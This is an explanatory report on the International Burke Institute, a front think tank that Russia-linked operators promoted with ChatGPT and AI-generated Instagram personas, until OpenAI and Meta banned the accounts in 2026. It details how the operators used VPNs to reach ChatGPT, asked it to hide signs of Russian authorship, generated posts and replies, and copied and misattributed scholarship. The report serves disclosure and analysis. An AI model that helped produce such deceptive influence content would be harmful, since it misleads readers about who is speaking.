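# The International Burke Institute and the Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned in August 2026

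## What OpenAI reported, and the background to it

On August 25, 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, a short report on a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it had banned. The accounts very likely originated in Russia. Their operators had used them to promote the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel and a website at ibi.institute. They mostly had ChatGPT write social media posts that pointed to the site, which contained copied academic articles, a list of eminent experts and a "sovereignty" index that rated Russia favorably. Few people appear to have seen the posts, but the case drew attention because of the effort behind them. OpenAI wrote that it had never before disrupted a Russia-linked operation that "went to such elaborate lengths".

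Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, reached a similar judgment in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. She called the operation's reach modest and its infrastructure notable. CFR had its own reason to look into the institute, whose website listed at least three current and former CFR experts who had never heard of it.

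### Covert influence operations

A covert influence operation, as OpenAI uses the term, is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they want. This concealment distinguishes it from open state propaganda. When Russia's foreign ministry or its state broadcaster RT praises Russian policy, the audience knows who is speaking and can discount the message, which the audience of a covert operation can't do. The banned accounts fit this part of the definition because their operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for English text, and told it to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

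A covert operation can spread messages that aren't false. Plenty of Germans hold the ordinary political opinion that Germany relies too heavily on American military bases. That opinion becomes part of a covert operation when a Russian operator posts it under the name of an invented German. Most of the articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's site were genuine scholarship copied from elsewhere, and the deception was about who was presenting them and why.

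A persona is an invented person of this sort, presented online as real with a name, a photo and a biography. Personas are not new, but AI has made them easier to create. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which covers Facebook and Instagram, uses the phrase "full-stack synthetic personas" for accounts whose profile photo, videos, biography and supporting research all come from AI tools. Its example is the network that promoted the institute.

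A fake think tank is a persona in the form of an organization. Think tanks research public policy and publish the results for officials, journalists and the public, and in most countries anyone can start one without a license or accreditation. Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* explains that instead of sharing an openly pro-Kremlin post, a user can point to a "study" or an index from a body with an international name and a roster of experts. Readers who would ignore an anonymous account may well consider such a study. A journalist on deadline may cite it, and the institute can then use the citation to seem credible to the next journalist.

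Influencing search engines and chatbots is another reason for operators to build a fake think tank. In June 2026, two months before OpenAI's report, *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) described leaked documents from a private Russian agency that planned a network of reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks. The agency wanted to shape the information AI chatbots draw on as well as what people read. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) described a case from outside Russia, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm working for the Israeli government had created. The institute published more than 100 reports without bylines in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

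Meta found a variant in Moldova, where ANO Dialog, a state-linked Russian organization, and a Russian public relations firm ran opinion surveys with leading questions under the name of a fictitious research institute. They then advertised the results as trustworthy statistics.

### Why companies judge behavior and not opinions

Meta prohibits such networks under its rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior, which covers groups of accounts and Pages that work together under false identities to mislead people about who runs them. Meta enforces the rule based on the deception and coordination, regardless of what the accounts post or whether the people behind them are foreign or domestic.

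The report that covers the institute also describes a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria that had set up invented local news sites with fake journalists. The network called for support for Ukraine's military and warned of Russian influence in the European Union, roughly the opposite of what the institute's promoters were arguing. Meta removed 72 Facebook accounts and 16 Instagram accounts belonging to it. They had broken the same rule in the same way as the accounts promoting the institute, which were also removed.

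There are good reasons to police deceptive behavior rather than opinions. A company that removed opinions would have to decide which views on NATO or the war in Ukraine are acceptable, and it would silence many people who sincerely hold the others. Deceptive behavior is a narrower target, and a platform can test for it with data it already has, such as which accounts share an operator or who pays for the ads. The test also still works when the posts are better written. Meta identified some form of generative AI in every coordinated inauthentic network it described in the report, and says it found those networks through behavior, technical traces and the connections between accounts.

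A rule against false identities does not cover people who spread the same material under their own names. That matters for the institute because OpenAI found online traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented it in article submissions and at conferences. If some of them believed in the work and hid nothing, the rule might not apply to them. Meta can also enforce the rule only on its own services. It can delete a Facebook Page, but it does not host ibi.institute, and Brandt found the site still live and publishing after both Meta and OpenAI had acted.

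OpenAI also had a simpler reason to ban the accounts, because it does not allow access to its models from Russia. The operators got around this restriction with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user is connecting from.

By 2026 this sort of exposure had become fairly routine. Meta has published reports on adversarial threats since 2017 and attributes 53 of the networks it has disrupted to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. OpenAI was reporting on covert operations by May 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024), the cases then included Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation known for imitating real news websites, which had used OpenAI's models to translate articles, write headlines and turn news stories into Facebook posts. In June 2026, Google analysts Sadowski and Wahlstrom judged in *The Bear Necessities*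 that the wider pro-Russia influence ecosystem had changed from a tool of the war in Ukraine back into a global strategic asset.

### Timeline

OpenAI believed that nobody had publicly reported the campaign before. By then the institute's web address was about a year and a half old.

- February 2025: Someone registered the domain ibi.institute.
- September 2025: The earliest articles in OpenAI's later sample of 36 date from this month, and the latest from May 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, looked the site up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found nothing published there before October 2025. Either somebody backdated the first articles or the archive missed them.
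- July 17, 2026: OpenAI recorded the list of experts on the site, which included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky.
- August 25, 2026: OpenAI published its report. The French newspaper Le Monde ran an article based on the findings the same day.
- August 26, 2026: The institute rejected Le Monde's account in a statement, as The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation* recounts.
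- August 27, 2026: Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in Fortune that one listed expert had not known the site was using her name. The site had also changed the credit on one copied article since OpenAI's report came out.
- Around the start of September 2026: Meta's report, with August on its cover, described the removal of the institute's network from Facebook and Instagram. CFR published Brandt's analysis, which draws on it.
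- September 14, 2026: Nearly three weeks after the exposure, International Business Times' *The Burke Index* (2026) presented the institute's index as an attempt to measure how far states can decide for themselves.
- October 7, 2026: The Czech investigative outlet investigace.cz published its own inquiry, Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*. An English version by Šlerka followed on October 8 at VSquare, a site for investigative journalism from Central Europe.
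- October 9, 2026: News outlets began to report a further OpenAI disclosure about operations run from Russia and Iran, among them Euronews' *Iran et Russie utilisent ChatGPT pour une propagande de faux journalistes* (2026). Between them, the two operations used fake journalists and a front research center, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Фальшивые журналисты и подставной исследовательский центр* (2026).
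- October 23, 2026: The institute's website turned into a parody within hours of an investigation by the Russian outlet The Insider. According to The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026), the analysis and country rankings gave way to pictures of Ilya Gambashidze, the head of a Kremlin-linked disinformation operation, in boxer shorts, with joke advertisements for his own brand of underwear.

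### What each source could see

OpenAI had the operators' prompts and ChatGPT's replies, and it found text from those replies in public posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. This is strong evidence that the accounts produced the posts. The evidence about who ran the accounts is weaker. OpenAI wrote that they "very likely" originated in Russia and mentioned the Russian prompts and the VPNs, but it published no technical records that an outsider could check and did not give the number of accounts. OpenAI could say that its models had not generated the articles on the institute's website, but its other findings about the site came from reading the pages and searching for the originals, which any reader could repeat.

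Meta saw the accounts, Pages, Instagram personas and advertising payments on its own platforms. It reported links to "actors in Russia" without describing them. Meta investigated because OpenAI had passed it information, so the two companies did not discover the network independently, though Meta used its own data. Meta wrote that the operators had created a fabricated think tank, whereas OpenAI said it could not determine how the operators, the institute and the people in Israel were related. Meta publishes some technical indicators from its cases, which outside researchers can test.

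Journalists had no access to either company's records, so they worked from the public website and its archived versions and contacted the listed experts. Quiroz-Gutierrez phoned Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, who said she had no association with the institute. Šlerka got much the same answer from Radim Polčák, vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno. Brandt could draw on colleagues at CFR. These firsthand accounts are the best available evidence of whether the experts had agreed to appear on the site, but they don't show who put them there.

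Šlerka also had leaked documents from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations and IT company that Meta links to Doppelganger. They show the company planning influence operations as early as 2024. Unlike account data, leaked plans record what an agency intended or what it told its clients it was doing. *Projects 2026*, an English translation of one such plan, opens with a warning that its figures are the agency's own targets and claims of progress. The first project it lists is "Think Tank", with a website already built, an English version online and work on concealment under way. Linking such an entry to a particular website requires further evidence, such as a matching domain, date or text.

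## What the operators used ChatGPT and other AI tools for

The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's website, reply to strangers on Substack, write German posts for a Telegram channel, design logos for a dozen such channels, and summarize the channels' activity in Russian. OpenAI said its models did not write the website's articles or country reports. On Instagram, Meta found invented commentators with AI-generated faces speaking to the camera. It did not name the tools that produced them.

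### From a Russian prompt to an English post

Because OpenAI does not serve Russia, the operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs. They typed their requests in Russian and usually got English text back. The text then appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack or Telegram. OpenAI does not describe any software that posted it automatically, so someone may have copied and pasted it.

An operator working this way does not need to write good English, because ChatGPT composes and translates in one step. According to Brandt, one of AI's main contributions to the campaign was that it let the operators promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that used to expose such campaigns.

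OpenAI did not publish the wording of the instruction to hide signs of Russian authorship or say which signs the operators had in mind. Common signs in English include a missing "the" or "a", since Russian has no articles, and idioms translated word for word. A Russian émigré who writes about politics might make the same request to keep strangers from guessing where they come from, but an innocent explanation is much less plausible when the same users disguise their location and their text appears on the accounts of people who probably do not exist.

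The instruction could hide the operators only from their readers, since OpenAI had the Russian prompts. A human translator would have left no such record with an AI company. OpenAI wrote that the case shows how a supporting use of AI can expose a broader operation.

The operators used ChatGPT in a simple way by the standards of 2026. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a commercial operation in Israel that connected an AI platform directly to clusters of fake accounts, which then mass-produced comments tailored to the posts they appeared under. OpenAI reports no such setup here and writes that the operators used ChatGPT only for "isolated promotional posts". Neither company describes the use of AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Meta had not yet seen hostile groups of any kind use agents extensively.

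### Posts and replies that promoted the institute

Some of the promotional posts came from accounts with the institute's name and logo. Others came from accounts that looked like those of everyday users but mainly posted the institute's articles. OpenAI calls these users "likely inauthentic", a reasonable qualifier because some could be real employees or enthusiasts. But OpenAI also matched posts to text from the banned accounts, so the operators had written some of the text even if a real person owned one of these profiles.

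Readers recognize advertising when an institute posts a link to its own article, but the same link looks like a recommendation when it comes from an account that appears to belong to an unconnected person. Several such posts can make an obscure institute seem to have readers.

ChatGPT had little reason to refuse these requests. Any press office might ask for a LinkedIn post about an article on migration, and many of the articles on the site were real scholarship. Someone can detect the deception only by looking at a user's requests together, along with the user's location and the accounts where the text is posted. OpenAI did not say whether ChatGPT had refused any of the requests.

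The operators also looked for readers on Substack, a newsletter platform. They had ChatGPT write replies to posts by real users on a range of topics, and the institute's account published them. The replies typically included a request to follow the institute's channel.

An account with few subscribers can reach a newsletter's writer and readers by replying to its posts. Doing this by hand means reading each post and answering it in passable English. ChatGPT makes that quick enough to repeat under many newsletters. OpenAI published a screenshot of one reply but did not say how many there were, so it is unclear how heavily the operators relied on this method.

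In its answer to Le Monde, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, the institute argued that third parties' use of its name or publications is not in itself "evidence of cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". This is true in general, since strangers can quote any think tank's work, but it applies better to the accounts that appeared to belong to everyday users than to those carrying the institute's name. OpenAI refers to "official IBI accounts" and says that the institute's Substack account posted replies the operators had generated. If that account was official, whoever controlled it either wrote the prompts or took text from those who did. The institute could still answer that strangers had set up the account in its name, and OpenAI has not published the records that would settle the question.

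### Lahme Ente and the other Telegram channels

Two of the operators also worked on channels on the messaging app Telegram that were not openly connected to the institute. One used ChatGPT to write posts in German for a channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"). The posts routinely criticized Ukraine, the European Union and the German government and called for better relations with Russia. Ynetnews, relying on the German magazine Der Spiegel, gives two of the channel's recent headlines as "What Is NATO Hiding From Us?" and "Europe's Inevitable Downfall". Nobody has said whether ChatGPT wrote either item.

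Lahme Ente was much blunter than the institute, which presented itself as a scholarly body. Brandt writes that the operation's posts in general tended to criticize Ukraine, the EU and other Western governments. OpenAI describes the posts on Lahme Ente that way and reports similar criticism in the country reports on the institute's website, but it describes most of the other ChatGPT posts simply as promotion.

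The German posts resembled those from an earlier operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Helgoland Bite”* (2025) describes accounts, apparently from Russia, that used the company's models to write in German about that year's federal election and to criticize the United States and NATO. The material appeared on X and on a Telegram channel called "Nachhall von Helgoland". The two cases are similar in language, platform and politics, but the same would be true of many pro-Russian operations aimed at Germany, and OpenAI has not said that the same people ran both.

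A second operator, who also produced content about the institute, had ChatGPT make logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including Lahme Ente. Together, the channels focused on Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. Some occasionally posted about the institute or shared its posts. That alone would be weak evidence of a connection, because anyone can share a post, but the logos show that someone promoting the institute also helped to set up or restyle the channels.

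They do not show who wrote for the channels. OpenAI calls all of them "the operation's Telegram channels", but it reports that ChatGPT wrote posts only for Lahme Ente. For "American Observer", a channel that posed as an American outlet, it mentions a profile picture and requests for summaries. The channel's description was in such odd English that ChatGPT is unlikely to have written it. Brandt's point about AI removing language mistakes therefore applies only to the text that the operators ran through ChatGPT, which was not all of their text.

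The second operator also repeatedly asked ChatGPT for summaries, in Russian, of what these channels had been doing. OpenAI mentions the requests without interpreting them, but the operator may have had to report to someone who read Russian, such as a manager or a client. The repetition would fit regular reporting, and a manager in Russia might not be able to follow channels aimed at five different countries. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) provides a precedent, describing activity from Russia that looked like the work of a marketing company, which would have clients who expect reports on the work they pay for.

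The operator might also have wanted the summaries for personal use, perhaps to keep up with channels that colleagues were writing. That would still suggest a division of labor, since someone who writes every post on a channel has little need for a summary of it. Under either explanation, it is unclear who employed the operator.

### What ChatGPT did not make

Some accounts overstate ChatGPT's role. According to the summary line above Brandt's article, the operation "used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute", with papers and an index. Brandt's text more accurately describes the operators using AI to promote the institute. Ynetnews writes that they used ChatGPT to draft "comments and articles". The comments are well documented, but OpenAI says its models generated neither the articles on the website nor the reports that compared or criticized countries.

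Besides the copied scholarship, the site carried articles that appeared to have been written by a speaker of a Slavic language and machine-translated into English. Machine translation is a form of AI, so the site probably involved some AI, but translating a finished article is a much smaller role than writing one.

OpenAI can speak only for its own models, so its statement leaves open whether someone used another company's chatbot to write some of the country reports. OpenAI also did not explain how it had checked, or how anyone had arrived at the index scores those reports relied on.

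The institute's website went on publishing after the ban, and copying an article from a university press requires no AI. Closing the accounts would have interrupted the supply of research if ChatGPT had been producing it, at least until the operators found another model. Instead, the operators lost a convenient source of advertising copy, which other chatbots can also write.

### The invented commentators on Instagram

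Meta published its findings on August 27, two days after OpenAI, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Meta began with information from OpenAI and found that the network promoting the institute included Instagram accounts in the names of fictitious analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. AI tools had generated their profile photos and short videos (Reels) in which the same faces spoke to the camera.

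Fake accounts have long used invented profile photos, so a wary user may look for other signs that a person is real. A video of the same face talking seems to provide one. Writing about another Russian network, which targeted Armenia, Meta noted that keeping a face consistent between photos and video would previously have taken significant manual effort. Meta also found that forensic analysis could still identify AI-generated video in most of the cases it reviewed, though few people who see a Reel will do that analysis.

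Meta removed eight Instagram accounts, seven Facebook accounts and nine Pages from the institute's network. It did not say how many of the Instagram accounts had videos of this sort, so there may have been only a few "full-stack" personas.

On the day of Meta's release, Paganini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* that the operation "did not rely on dramatic deepfakes". That is still defensible if a deepfake means a forged video of a real person, because Meta describes only invented people. But readers who saw only the early coverage could easily conclude that the operation used AI only for text and logos.

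The evidence does not support attributing the videos to ChatGPT. OpenAI mentions no videos or portraits among the banned accounts' requests, and Instagram is not among the platforms where it found their output. Meta notes elsewhere in its report that threat actors typically use a variety of models. In the "Stop News" case, OpenAI found that the operators used other companies' AI tools to make videos, which they posted on YouTube. A similar mix of tools is likely here, though neither company has shown that the people who wrote the ChatGPT prompts also made the Reels.

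Meta describes the AI-generated material behind these personas as "including bios, research articles, and/or graphics." Such material gives people something to find when they look up an invented expert. The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether AI wrote any research articles in this network. If it did, that would not contradict OpenAI's statement, which is about the articles on the institute's website and covers only OpenAI's own models.

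According to Meta, the operators also tried to place fabricated research papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. Meta did not identify the papers. *The Sovereignty Gap* (2026), which promotes the institute's index, appeared in May on a political science preprint server, which publishes papers before other scholars have reviewed them. It could be one of the papers Meta meant, but that is a guess. A real person may have submitted it, since OpenAI found signs that people in Israel had represented the institute in article submissions. No one has shown that AI wrote it.

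## The website and its copied articles

Most of the posts the operators generated with ChatGPT promoted articles on ibi.institute. The site looked like an ordinary think tank's, with a good deal of serious research, until the parody replaced it in October 2026.

### What a visitor saw

The site described the institute as an "expert community" and gave a mailing address in Tel Aviv. It published the sovereignty index, research articles, analyses of international politics and reports on individual countries. It also listed experts, hundreds of them according to Šlerka, who had their own author pages. The author page that OpenAI reproduced in its report showed a photo, an affiliation and an article that the expert had supposedly written.

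The institute also claimed partners including the United Nations, UNICEF, UNESCO, the World Bank and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which studies arms and conflict. All five told The Insider that they had never worked with the Burke Institute.

Brandt noted that the institute listed no founder or leader. Think tanks usually name their director and staff, partly so that readers can judge who is behind the research. The site's long list of eminent outside experts could easily distract from this omission by giving readers other names to look up.

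In a statement that The Jerusalem Post quotes, the institute said it had deliberately chosen Israel as "a natural setting for independent thought". The Insider found that the institute had been a registered nonprofit in Israel since July 2025, but registration doesn't show that any researchers worked at the address.

### The 36 articles that OpenAI checked

OpenAI reviewed a sample of 36 articles that the site linked to its listed experts and dated between September 2025 and May 2026. It found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, and some of the originals were years old.

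OpenAI did not describe its method, but anyone can do this kind of check by pasting a distinctive sentence into a search engine and comparing the results. Repeating OpenAI's exact count is harder because the company did not list the 36 articles and, since the parody went up, a reader would need archived copies of the site.

OpenAI did not comment on the other two articles. They may be original, or they may be copies of articles that are behind a paywall or in another language, so 34 is best read as a minimum.

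Copies made up 94% of the sample, but OpenAI did not say how it chose the articles. If it chose them at random, the usual statistical margin for such a small sample would put the share of copies among all the expert-linked articles between about 81% and 99%. But investigators looking for deception may well start with the articles that seem most out of place, such as one on migration credited to a food scientist, and a sample chosen that way would overstate the share.

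The 94% figure also does not apply to the whole site. The sample did not cover the country reports, which OpenAI discusses separately, and OpenAI thought that some other articles were machine translations from a Slavic language. OpenAI says only that "many" of the site's articles came from real academic writings. The share across the whole site could be far below 94%, and nobody has published a full count.

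OpenAI says that the site carried copied work "sometimes with false attribution". It describes two wrong credits in detail but does not say how many there were in total. Several news reports overstated this. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that OpenAI had found 34 of the 36 to be real academic articles "misattributed to other authors", and Ynetnews wrote that all 34 had appeared under "misleading or false attribution". The Jerusalem Post correctly reported that some of the articles had incorrect attributions.

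One article in Quiroz-Gutierrez's reporting seems to have carried its real author's name. Susan Ariel Aaronson, the George Washington University professor who denied any link to the institute, had written the article that the site posted with her listing. She wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It is not known whether the article was among OpenAI's 36.

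Ynetnews' wording is easier to defend than Fortune's, because an article can name the right author and still mislead readers into thinking that the author wrote it for the institute. The number of wrong names still matters, because miscrediting all 34 articles would be hard to explain as anything but a policy of reassigning other people's work, while a smaller number could also come from carelessness. Exaggerating the number also makes the claim easier for the institute to deny, since a single correctly credited article is enough to refute it.

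### Yunas Samad's article

One of the two wrong credits that OpenAI describes is on an article about the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, a collection of Chinese-backed infrastructure projects in Pakistan. The original, *The China-Pakistan Economic Corridor* (Samad, 2025), argues that the corridor failed to deliver the growth and cohesion it promised and instead exposed deep problems in how Pakistan is governed. Yunas Samad is an emeritus professor at the University of Bradford and a research fellow at LUMS, a university in Lahore. Cambridge University Press published the 25-page article online on July 7, 2025, in the journal *Critical Pakistan Studies*.

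The institute's site credited the article to a professor at the University of Nottingham who specializes in South Asian politics. The credit was plausible, because a suspicious reader who looked up the professor would have found a real academic who might well write about Pakistan. To discover the problem, the reader would have had to search for the article instead of its supposed author.

The misattribution could also hurt both academics, because Samad lost credit for his work and the professor in Nottingham appeared to have claimed someone else's work as their own.

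OpenAI thought the wrong credits were probably deliberate, suggesting that someone wanted authentic content on the site while obscuring where it came from. That would explain the Samad case well, but somebody filling hundreds of author pages in a hurry could also attach an article to the wrong one by mistake. A mix-up is especially plausible for the migration article, where the food scientist, Kate Howell, has nearly the same name as one of the real authors, Kate Hooper. OpenAI published no messages or instructions that show what the site's builders intended.

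The article, a critical study of a Chinese project in Pakistan, has little to do with Ukraine or NATO, and it does not obviously help Russia, which is on good terms with China. Whoever copied it probably cared more about having a respectable piece of political science than about its conclusions.

### When the articles went online

The site filled up quickly. Its domain was registered on February 22, 2025, but according to Šlerka it still showed only a placeholder page in July. The institute became very active only in late summer.

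The earliest articles are dated September 2025. This fits Šlerka's account better than the Wayback Machine's archive, in which Quiroz-Gutierrez found nothing published before October.

A gap in the archive could explain this. The Wayback Machine saves copies of individual pages at irregular intervals, and it may seldom visit a new site that few other sites link to. An article could therefore have been online for weeks in September before the archive saved it. Quiroz-Gutierrez did not say how many copies from that autumn the archive holds. A saved copy of an empty site from late September would be much stronger evidence than no copy at all.

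Backdating is also possible. Most publishing software lets an editor put any date on an article, and a longer history makes a site look more established. But a few extra weeks would have helped the institute very little, particularly as it openly presented itself as founded in 2025, and someone inventing a history would probably have chosen earlier dates. The dates could also be innocent if staff prepared the first articles in September and opened the site in October without changing them.

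The archive gap seems the most likely explanation, given Šlerka's evidence of activity in late summer, but the evidence is limited. Social media posts could help settle the question, because platforms record when a user posts a link. A September post linking to one of the articles would show that the article was already online.

Whichever explanation is right, the dates also made a collection of older work look like the steady output of an active institute. The migration article first appeared in April 2025, but the institute's copy was dated January 21, 2026. Samad's article can't have been copied before July 2025, and if it was in OpenAI's sample, as the report implies, the site dated it at least eight weeks after the original.

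### The open-access library

The institute explained the copied articles in its reply to Le Monde, saying that it publishes original research and also keeps an "open-access library" of important works by contemporary scholars of sovereignty, "with full source attribution". Open-access works are free to read, and often others may republish them.

If this description were accurate, OpenAI's figure would be much less damaging. Universities and research organizations run online collections that consist almost entirely of previously published work, and people don't generally consider them deceptive. The 34 copies would not disprove the claim to original research either, because that research could have been in parts of the site that OpenAI did not sample.

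Samad's article would even have been a suitable item for such a library. Samad published it under a Creative Commons Attribution license, which lets anyone copy and distribute the text without asking, provided that they properly cite the original. The institute was therefore free to put the whole article on its site. It only had to say who wrote it and where it came from, and it named the wrong person. (Other articles may have had stricter terms.)

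The Burke Institute's site also misattributed the migration article. Meghan Benton, Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan and Kate Hooper of the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank, wrote it. Someone changed the credit to Hooper only after OpenAI had published the mistake. The new credit was more accurate, but Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions only Hooper in it, which leaves out the other two authors. The omission and the timing would weaken a claim by the Burke Institute that it was acting as a library correcting its catalog.

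Aaronson's article is the example most favorable to the institute. The site named the right author and linked to a download of the article. Quiroz-Gutierrez does not say whether the page named the original publisher, so it is unclear whether even this attribution was "full".

The author pages are also hard to reconcile with the library defence. A library can hold a book by Noam Chomsky without claiming him as a member of staff, but the institute presented the people whose work it had copied as its own experts. Neither Aaronson, whose article the institute credited correctly, nor the others who have spoken publicly had agreed to this. The institute also included a food scientist, who does not belong in a collection of works by scholars of sovereignty.

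The institute may have attributed many of the 34 copies properly, but it claimed "full" attribution, and two documented errors show that this was untrue. Brandt points out that nobody signed the statement, so it did not identify anyone who could answer for the errors.

### What the copied scholarship was good for

Copying real research is a quick way to make a new website look serious. A scholar may need months to write an article like Samad's, and editors and reviewers then spend more time on it, but someone can copy it in minutes. That would help to explain how the institute's website went from a parking page in July 2025 to a wide range of research by the following summer.

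The articles are also good. A journalist or student deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar think tank will often check whether an article or two makes sense and perhaps look up the author. Genuine scholarship does well in such a quick check because it has proper references and careful reasoning, and lacks the generic phrasing that makes some readers suspect a chatbot. The Insider mistakenly wrote that operators had used ChatGPT to create the institute's published material, but human experts had written these articles.

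The country reports were often polemical, especially about France, Germany and the European Union. On a site of their own, they would have looked like political commentary from an unknown source, but on ibi.institute they appeared alongside work from Cambridge University Press and established think tanks. A reader who had just found a sound article on migration there might reasonably assume that the editors had held a report on Germany to the same standards.

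There is no direct evidence of how many readers reasoned this way. OpenAI inferred the purpose from the content and published no visitor numbers. The inference is sensible, though, because copied articles on Pakistan or migration would otherwise be of little use to people who mainly wanted to criticize Western governments.

A copied article is also easier to expose than an invented one, because a single search can bring up the original, usually with a date and the real author's name on it. An investigator who suspects that an article is invented has no original to compare it with.

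## The sovereignty index

The institute took the numbers in its country reports from its own ranking, the Burke Sovereignty Index. Šlerka calls the index the institute's main product, and OpenAI considered it the most notable feature of the campaign. The copied articles made the site look scholarly, but their conclusions were those of their real authors. The index let the institute publish its own conclusions about any country as a number that others could quote.

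### What the index claims to measure

According to the institute, the index measures the "true sovereignty" of nearly 200 countries. In international law, a state is generally either sovereign or not, and Portugal is as sovereign as China. The institute meant something closer to freedom of action. A promotional article that International Business Times labels "Contributor Content" describes the aim as measuring which decisions a state can make alone, carry out, and stick to when they have harmful consequences.

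It is reasonable to measure a country's dependence on foreign suppliers, because a country that buys all its gas from one neighbor may think twice before voting against that neighbor at the United Nations, even if it is legally sovereign. According to the article, the index counts trade as a weakness only if the country could not replace the supplier within a reasonable time, so having one source of gas is much worse than having five.

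The index covers seven areas of sovereignty: political, economic, technological, informational, cultural, cognitive and military. ("Cognitive sovereignty" is not a standard term in political science, and the name gives little idea of what it covers.) Each area has seven indicators, 49 in total. A country can score up to 100 points in each area and 700 overall, so the institute probably adds up the seven scores.

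The scores combine statistics with expert opinion. *When Small Countries Take Technical Sovereignty into Their Own Hands* (2026), one of several articles about the index on the commentary site Foreign Policy Blogs, mentions national statistics, UN and World Bank data, and assessments by "hundreds of specialists worldwide". According to Šlerka, the institute claims more than 100 experts from 50 countries.

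Even if that claim is true, the panel had no expert from about 150 of the ranked countries. Nearly 200 countries and 49 indicators are a lot for a group of that size, though outsiders can judge a country competently. It is also unclear who these experts were. Several people on the website's general list of experts had never heard of the institute, which is a good reason to doubt its other claims about experts.

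### Why a ranking led by the United States can favor Russia

Šlerka reports that the United States ranked first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that the institute used the index "to praise Russia and denigrate Western countries".

But fourth place puts Russia above Ukraine, the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union. A German or French reader would see Russia ranked as more independent than their own country, and that comparison matters more to the campaign's message than the one between Russia and the United States.

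The order at the top also makes the table more believable. Most people would expect the United States and China to be near the top of such a ranking, and many would dismiss a table with Russia first as propaganda. But there is no evidence that anyone arranged the order for this reason, and the United States might well come first in an honest version of the same index.

The American lead even supports the reports' account of Europe, in which Western countries are losing their independence to Washington, NATO and the EU. A powerful United States with dependent allies fits that account better than a weak one would.

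Russia's high score also has some basis in what the index claims to measure. Russia has nuclear weapons, exports energy and grain, and runs its own payment card network. But it now relies heavily on China to supply electronics and buy its oil, and the index is supposed to penalize such dependence on a single partner.

The choice to rank countries by sovereignty probably helped Russia more than any individual score, since Russia would do much worse in a ranking of political freedom or living standards. International Business Times explains that the index does not assess how democratic a country is or whether its policies are right. A government can therefore score well even if it uses its freedom of action to invade a neighbor.

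The Russian government also talks about sovereignty in these terms. Timofey Bordachev, a program director at the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign policy forum, writes that Vladimir Putin has called "genuine sovereignty" the main condition for a country's success in the new era. The similar wording is only weak evidence of a connection, since European politicians and think tanks also often talk about sovereignty.

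The evidence that the index criticized the West is stronger than the evidence that it praised Russia. All the extracts OpenAI published from the reports are about Western countries, and none contains praise for Russia. The claim of praise depends on Russia's rank and on OpenAI's description of material it did not quote. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the index appeared designed to praise Russia "and its allies", which OpenAI had not said.

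### The country reports

According to OpenAI, some of the institute's reports compared two countries. Others covered individual countries, especially those that had criticized Russia's war on Ukraine, such as France and Germany.

The report on France covered what it called "ten years of Macronism", after President Emmanuel Macron, a former Rothschild banker. It claimed that France had been "opened like a safe with historical capital" and that someone was now selling it off in parts. The report on Germany called for "real military sovereignty, not dependence on American bases", and for politicians whose first loyalty was to Germans and not to "corporate boards of directors in New York". The last phrase may allude to Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025 and had earlier chaired the supervisory board of the German arm of BlackRock, a New York investment company.

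An index can't support claims like these. A low military score might reflect the number of American soldiers in Germany, but no statistic shows whom a politician is loyal to. The reports present the accusations alongside the scores, so a careless reader could easily mistake them for findings.

Another article about Germany shows why OpenAI suspected machine translation from a Slavic language. It referred to "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the government of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens that Germans call the traffic-light coalition after the parties' colors. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, and an English or German speaker would be very unlikely to use it. This is evidence about the language of one article and doesn't identify the writer.

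The report on the United States used the country's first place in the index to portray a decline. It described Donald Trump arriving in Beijing with "the No. 1 sovereignty index in the world" and then taking steps that amounted to a "voluntary reduction in autonomy".

OpenAI's example for the EU is a report comparing Slovakia and Italy, whose title calls them "Hostage-Countries of the 'Big' Union". According to Decode39's *Russia’s AI influence playbook reaches Italy*, the underlying message is that Italy is sovereign on paper but held back by its membership in the EU, the euro and NATO. The article adds that Italians already argue about all of these things. The report's writer could therefore attach an existing grievance to an index instead of inventing one.

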